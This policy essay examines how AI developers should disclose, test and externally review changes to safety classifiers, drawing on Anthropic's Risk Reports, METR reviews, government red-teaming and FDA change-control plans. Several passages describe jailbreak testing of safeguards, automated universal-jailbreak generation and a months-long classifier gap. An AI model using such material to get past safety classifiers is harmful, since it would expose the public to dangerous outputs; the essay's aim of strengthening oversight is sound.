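Loosening a classifier triggers neither clause by itself, because it doesn't make a model better at AI research or remove anything from a report. The Trust might hear of the change in one of its regular briefings and ask for a review, but reviewers would assess a Risk Report, and the latest one would describe the old classifier. The next report could be six months away. After giving it to the board and the Trust, Anthropic has a week to pass it to reviewers, and it asks for public comments within 30 days. So an outside opinion could arrive about seven months after the change, or eight if the change came just after the latest report's coverage date.

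Compulsory reviews may soon become more common, because Anthropic now says it has met the automated-research threshold. But it based this claim on future models, so it could argue that it still has no highly capable model. If it accepts that the clause applies, outsiders will have to examine every section of a heavily redacted report, including any on biology safeguards.

The August Risk Report shows how much depends on Anthropic's own judgement. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", roughly the level at which the threshold applies. In the private version, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, according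 to Zinner.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk was low but says Anthropic's models might already have crossed the threshold in July, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not. Readers couldn't have known from the public report how close the company was to the point where outside review might become compulsory, and they learned it only because Anthropic had voluntarily agreed to METR's review.

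Williams and Freund criticise these narrow conditions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, writing that without broader outside review, Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework".

### What METR found in the February report

METR's most instructive review covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research.

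Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 could have chosen it while thinking the chance was 40%. Five people initially chose something else. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question.

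METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that this evidence was inadequate. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests supported that conclusion and months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. It said it would probably have disagreed with the report if it had relied on the report alone.

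METR expected Anthropic to respond by stating that one respondent had never directly answered and by adding the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements. These corrections would make the report more accurate but would not fix its main weaknesses. The survey's answer options would still be too coarse, and Anthropic would still be assuming, without an explicit argument, that AI research is a good early indicator for other dangerous fields.

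A reviewer could reach a similar verdict on a safeguard change such as Anthropic's August biology update. The company's conclusion may well be right, but its published evidence was thin. A reviewer with access to the test results could say whether they supported the conclusion, without revealing any missed prompts.

The February review was also slow and narrow. METR began on 6 March and delivered its final versions 52 days later, on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. Based on the dates in METR (2026), an earlier review of a report on Opus 4.6's sabotage risk took about a month from the report's publication.

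METR says it lacks expertise in chemical and biological weapons, and it didn't review the February report's two sections on them. Even a qualified reviewer probably wouldn't have discovered from those sections alone that the classifiers were off for contractors.

### Tests by government institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute attacks safeguards directly and publishes some of the results. Among other things, it measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. That time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* specifies that the comparison was between two models released six months apart and applied to certain kinds of malicious request.

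The figure is good evidence of a large improvement, but it isn't a precise ratio. When the weaker system takes only minutes to break, one lucky guess can greatly change the result. The figure also compares different models, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from their classifiers.

The institute could test a recalibration the same way, by attacking the same model behind the old classifier and the new one. If its experts needed seven hours to get past the old classifier and two to get past the new one, publishing those numbers would let the public know that protection had fallen without showing attackers how to exploit it.

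Such a test needn't take long. The AI Security Institute's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In longer work on biological safeguards with OpenAI and Anthropic, the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. It has also publicly introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

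However, the AI Security Institute describes its work with the two companies as voluntary, so a company can loosen a classifier without asking the institute to review the change. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's old and new cybersecurity safeguards in June 2026, but the public got only a general verdict. Governments have stronger powers than their institutes, as the export controls on Fable 5 showed, but cutting off an entire model is a crude way to object to one classifier.

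The two institutes can also work together. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment, listed by the AI Security Institute, of the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. That assessment did not test the model's safeguards, but sharing safeguard tests in the same way would save scarce staff time.

### Before release or after it

A company that urgently needs to tighten a threshold can't wait for outside reviewers, but they can review the change within a few weeks. By then they can check whether it worked, how many harmless requests it blocks, and whether the company still needs it.

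A planned loosening can usually wait for review, though the delay means blocking more harmless requests. On the hypothetical service described earlier, waiting two weeks before moving from the strict to the permissive setting would block 4.9 million more harmless requests and stop 140 more dangerous ones. If the company were installing a better classifier that missed no more dangerous requests than the current one, the delay would stop no additional dangerous requests. The company can't be confident which case applies until someone has tested the new system.

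Two weeks is long enough for a serious attack. Five people working full time would spend about 400 hours in total, and the four people who beat Anthropic's earlier classifiers in its public challenge needed about 50 hours on average. The company could run its silent trial on live traffic during the same two weeks, so the review might not delay the release.

Loosening a safeguard can be urgent too. When a faulty update made OpenAI's Codex block ordinary uploads in July 2026, a two-week review would only have prolonged the mistake. A company should be able to return to a previously reviewed classifier without asking permission first, unless attackers have since learned how to beat it.

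It would be sensible for the internal board to approve every change and for outside testers to attack the new system before the company materially loosens its safeguards. The testers wouldn't need a formal veto if the company promised in advance not to release a classifier until it had fixed every jailbreak they found above an agreed severity. They would at least know if the company broke that promise, and they should be free to say so publicly.

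Review after release is still necessary because attackers adapt to the new classifier. Anthropic ran bug bounties against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September 2026, a period that includes the August loosening. If participants attacked both versions, Anthropic may already have evidence about whether the change made jailbreaks easier to find, and an outside evaluator could check that evidence now.

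### Scarce and dependent reviewers

Deep reviews take a lot of skilled work. METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Comparing two classifiers is a much smaller task, but if each comparison took one specialist two weeks, a company that made one material change a month would still need that person for about half the year.

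External reviewers need to recognise a dangerous answer about virology, know how to attack a classifier, and have no ties to the company. Finding such people is probably harder than raising money, since METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. In its policy, Anthropic calls external review an experiment because no well-established organisations do this work. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organisations by committing to use them.

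Anthropic has since moved in that direction. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it was giving a METR team employee-like access and also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture. SecureBio seems better suited to review a biology classifier.

Critics doubt that evaluators in this position can be independent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He quotes METR's own acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. METR lacks the regulatory authority of the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, to whom Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators.

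METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models for the study. Its published criticisms suggest that it is willing to embarrass the company. But the terms of publication matter as much as that willingness. During the February review, Anthropic could veto publication entirely, although it didn't do so and redacted nothing. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, says that by October Anthropic had no veto over METR's risk analysis. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

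Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because researchers have no settled methods and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. She therefore wants the evidence itself to be public. Her objection is weaker for classifiers, because a company can make a precise claim, such as that the new version misses no more than the old one on a given set of prompts, and a reviewer can rerun the test. It is stronger for the further judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

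Giving outsiders access also creates a security risk. Attackers stole a key for public models from METR in March 2026, and in May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive but considers both incidents near-misses. A list of prompts that a weapons classifier fails to catch would be a much more valuable target. Reviewers can reduce the risk by working on the company's own equipment, as METR's embedded team does, but they then depend on the company even more.

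## A disclosure rule worked through on four changes

The rule below combines precedents, and no regulator or company has adopted it as a whole. Parts of it come from content moderation, the EU's code of practice, and Anthropic's public log of policy revisions. The idea of approving some changes in advance comes from medicine.

### How the FDA approves changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI software, which a manufacturer may want to retrain often. Since December 2022, a federal law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application.

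FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance each must reach.
- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release it. Developers must not see the test data. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original device and the latest version, and if a change fails, it records the failure and doesn't release the change.
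- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

One of the agency's hypothetical examples closely resembles a safeguard classifier. Software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and its maker wants fewer false alarms. The plan lets the maker retrain the software if false alarms fall significantly and the share of real emergencies it catches stays within a set margin of the original device's. An AI company could write a similar plan: "We may retrain the biology classifier to reduce false positives if the share of dangerous prompts it misses is at most one percentage point higher than the launch version's."

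A plan doesn't cover new uses. If the retrained alarm also turned out to predict instability before it began, the maker would need a new application to advertise that. A plan also doesn't cover a planned change if the maker departs from the protocol. In another of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer needs a new application because it has to judge its results against a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer).

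For a safeguard classifier, the reference standard is the set of written rules that experts use to label prompts as dangerous. A plan could therefore cover retraining under the same rules, but not rewriting the rules, as Anthropic did for biology in August 2026. It also shouldn't cover putting a much stronger model behind the classifier. An FDA plan likewise doesn't permit "unrestricted model replacement", according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*.

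A device that departs from its plan is generally illegal to sell, and the FDA can enforce these limits by seizing the device or seeking an injunction. The agency also recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests, the required performance and how users will hear about updates, but leave out trade secrets. Readers can then know the limits before the manufacturer makes the planned changes.

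Manufacturers have used such plans for real products. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears) and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. But Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had a plan, for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee. An AI company can foresee wanting fewer false positives, but not the next jailbreak, so a plan suits planned loosening better than emergency tightening.

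The comparison has two other weaknesses. Attackers reword their prompts to get past a classifier, while patients don't try to fool a heart alarm, so a plan for a classifier must include new red-teaming as well as a fixed set of test prompts. Also, a device maker wants a plan because it would otherwise have to wait for the FDA, but an AI company can already change its classifiers whenever it likes. The company would gain nothing from a plan unless unplanned loosening had to wait for outside review, as it would under the rule below. No agency approves AI safeguards in this way, so an outside evaluator would have to review the plan. If a large developer included the plan in its framework under California's SB 53, the law would require the developer to follow the plan.

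### The rule

1. **Log the change.** The company gives every recalibration a version number and records the date, reason, test results and approver internally. A public log lists every version number and date.
2. **Classify it.** The company records what it changed (threshold, classifier, rules, coverage or exemptions) and whether the change loosens or tightens the safeguard.
3. **Test whether it is material**, by comparing the new system with the last one the company fully assessed.
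4. **Decide who hears, and when**, using the table below.
5. **Decide on review.** An internal board approves every change. Outside testers attack a material loosening before release, unless a reviewed plan covers it.
6. **Publish.** A notice of a material change gives both the misses and the false positives, whichever way they moved.
7. **Check and correct.** The company retests on a date it has announced, and corrects the original notice if the results differ.

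| Change | Who hears | Deadline | Evidence | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent tightening | Users and the public; regulators and other developers get the technical details | Notice the same day; figures within 7 days | Share of the reported attacks blocked; extra false positives | Outside check within 30 days, when the change lapses unless the company renews it |
| Planned loosening | Users and the public; reviewers get the full results | By the day it takes effect | Misses and false positives before and after; time testers needed | Outside testers before release, or a reviewed plan |
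| Small shift | Readers of the public log | Log entry the same day; summary every three months | Total change since the last full assessment | Internal, until the total becomes material |
| Accidental gap | The regulator, then affected customers and the public | Regulator within 72 hours; public within 15 days; full account within 60 days | Length of the gap, exchanges affected, what a search found and couldn't check | Outside check of every route into the model |

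The deadlines are judgement calls, though the 72 hours and 15 days match New York's and California's respective limits for reporting serious incidents to the state. The quarterly summary could go in a document like Anthropic's Risk Report, which has included a heading for mitigation changes made since the previous report.

### An urgent tightening after a reported bypass

In this invented case, researchers show a company how to make its model write exploits. They report the technique on a Monday, when the company's classifier stops 20 of 200 variants of it. That afternoon the company lowers the classifier's threshold, and it then stops 170 of the 200. False positives rise from 0.5% to 2% of coding requests, or from 5,000 to 20,000 a day on a service that handles a million coding requests daily.

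The same-day notice warns programmers to expect more interruptions, gives the reason, and says when the change will end. It doesn't describe the technique, because 30 variants of it still work. The figures follow within a week.

Ten days later the company installs a retrained classifier that stops 196 of the variants and wrongly blocks 8,000 requests a day. This is looser than the emergency setting and tighter than the original, so the company could call the change a loosening or a tightening. Under the rule, the company must compare it with the original, the last version it fully assessed. If training on the new technique had made the classifier worse at catching older attacks, the company would have to treat the change as a loosening, even though the new classifier blocks more requests than the original.

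When Anthropic replaced its cybersecurity classifier in June 2026, it would have met the first deadline but missed the second, because it gave no figure for the extra false positives. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that the US government's testers reviewed the new safeguards before officials lifted the export controls. The testers had time because the model was offline, but a company whose model is still answering requests has to act before such a review.

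### A planned loosening with a retrained classifier

Suppose another company wants to block fewer harmless biology questions. It keeps its rules, retrains the classifier, and runs both versions on 2,000 dangerous prompts that its engineers have never seen. The old version misses 60 and the new one misses 64. The new one misses 18 prompts that the old one caught and catches 14 that the old one missed. The measured miss rate rises by 0.2 percentage points, with a 95% range from a fall of 0.4 to a rise of 0.8. That whole range is within the company's margin of one point.

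The change is still material, because the share of harmless biology questions that the company reroutes falls from 12% to 2% and users will notice. The company has no reviewed plan, so outside testers attack both versions for two weeks before release. Experts also read the 18 newly missed prompts in case they share a weakness. The company then publishes this notice:

> Version 8 of our biology safeguard replaces version 7 today, 2 March. Version 7 blocked too many ordinary health and study questions. We now send 2% of harmless biology questions to a weaker model, down from 12%. Virology and toxicology remain restricted. Of 2,000 dangerous test prompts, version 8 missed 3.2% and version 7 missed 3.0%. The true increase in misses could be as high as 0.8 percentage points; our limit is 1. Outside testers typically needed 38 hours to bypass version 8, compared with 41 for version 7. We are withholding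 the prompts, results by topic and exact threshold because they would help attackers. Two outside firms, named in our log, checked these figures. We will publish new results by 31 May.

A virologist can tell from this that nothing has changed for them, and a sceptic can see that protection may have fallen slightly. Anthropic's August post included nothing equivalent to the sentences about dangerous prompts and testers.

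If a bug bounty participant bypassed version 8 in 12 hours that April, the company would have to add this to the March notice. Someone who relied on the 38-hour figure could easily miss a correction that appeared only in a later post.

### A small shift, repeated every month

Suppose a third company, whose classifier also misses 60 of 2,000 test prompts, raises its threshold a little every month to reduce complaints. Each change lets through seven more of the prompts, or 0.35 percentage points. If the company tested each setting on new prompts, it couldn't tell a change that small from chance, which alone would move the result by half a point or more about one time in three. If it reused the same prompts, the difference couldn't be due to chance, because the classifier hasn't changed and a higher threshold can only let more through.

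| Shifts made | Prompts missed, out of 2,000 | Rise since last month | Rise since the last full assessment | Upper end of the 95% range for the total rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | – | – | – |
| 1 | 67 | 0.35 points | 0.35 points | 0.7 points |
| 2 | 74 | 0.35 points | 0.70 points | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 81 | 0.35 points | 1.05 points | 1.6 points |

The first shift needs only a log entry. With the second, the company can no longer rule out a total loss of more than one point, so it must treat the total as a planned loosening, which requires outside testing and a public notice. If it had used 8,000 prompts, it could have ruled out such a loss and made the second shift, though not the third. If nobody tracked the total, the classifier would miss 7.2% of the prompts after a year instead of 3.0%.

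Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, tested software that makes this kind of comparison automatically for medical AI. In one sepsis-prediction experiment, a retrained model needed a sensitivity of at least 0.66 and could fall no more than 0.015 below the first version's 0.723. One retrained version scored 0.702, which was above the minimum but 0.021 below the first version, so the system sent it for clinical review. The researchers had deliberately contaminated its training data, so the result shows only that the check works as designed.

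Their experiment with real brain scans is better evidence. Five versions in a row scored above the minimum but below the last released version. The system rejected all five, though they would have passed if a minimum score had been the only requirement.

But exceptions can undo this protection. In the next sepsis round, the complete system approved a version that scored only 0.697. A simpler set of its rules would have sent that version for review. An AI company should therefore have to log any decision to override the comparison.

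### A gap found months later

On 1 September a company discovers that its biology classifier hasn't been running on one partner's app since 1 March. The app has carried 30 million exchanges in that time. If one in a million was dangerous, the model received about 30 dangerous requests, and a classifier that misses 3% would have stopped about 29 of them.

The company restores the classifier at once and tells the regulator within 72 hours. It has 15 days to tell the public, which gives it time to look for the same fault on other routes before attackers read about it. It also has to correct every statement that the gap made false, such as a claim in a system card that the classifier covers all users.

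The full account must explain how much the company could check. Suppose it keeps conversations for 30 days, so only five million of the 30 million remain. It searches them with a slower, more accurate classifier, and its staff find nothing dangerous. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, there could still have been about three dangerous requests in that month and 18 over the six months. An announcement that the company had "found no evidence of misuse" would be true but leave this out.

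Finding no dangerous requests is also a little suspicious. If they occur at a rate of one in a million, the surviving records should contain about five, and the chance of there being none is under 1%. Either the app attracts fewer attackers than usual or the search missed them. The company can test the search by hiding known dangerous conversations among the records and counting how many it finds. An outside evaluator then checks every other way to access the model.

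Under this rule, Anthropic would have disclosed its 11-month contractor gap in a separate notice by mid-May 2026 at the latest. Instead, the public learned of it in mid-August, in the August Risk Report. Constantin considered the gap the most serious matter in the report, but most news coverage led with Anthropic's higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models.

### How companies could get round the rule

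A company could publish a notice that it had "refined its biology safeguards for a smoother experience", but readers would learn almost nothing beyond the fact that something changed. A notice should be specific enough that later evidence could prove it wrong. Evidence could disprove "missed 3.2% of 2,000 prompts", but hardly "would still generally trigger", the phrase Anthropic used in August.

Plans can be vague too. The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes to medical AI that the provider has defined in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A plan to "improve accuracy" would cover nearly any loosening. Even with a regulator involved, only 72% of the FDA plans in the study Eglovitch describes reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including how the manufacturer would notify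 users.

A change split into parts is harder to spot when the parts are of different kinds. A company could lose 0.4 points of protection by raising a threshold, 0.4 by dropping a topic from coverage and 0.4 by relaxing a rule. Each is under a one-point limit, but together they exceed it, so the company has to test the whole system against one set of prompts with fixed labels. The company could also lose almost four points a year without exceeding the limit if a full assessment every quarter set a new baseline. The FDA's requirement to compare each version with the original as well as the latest one prevents this. The quarterly summary should likewise give the total change since launch.

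A company that announces only good news will publicise a fall in false positives and keep quiet about misses. A standard form makes the omission more obvious, because the company has to fill in both figures or write "not measured". Consecutive version numbers also help, because if a company publishes notices for versions 8 and 11 but not 9 and 10, readers can look up the dates of the missing versions and ask what changed.

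A company could still record a material change as a minor one. An outside evaluator could check for that by picking 20 entries at random from the internal log and classifying them independently. If the company had misclassified a tenth of its entries, the evaluator would have about an 88% chance of finding at least one error.
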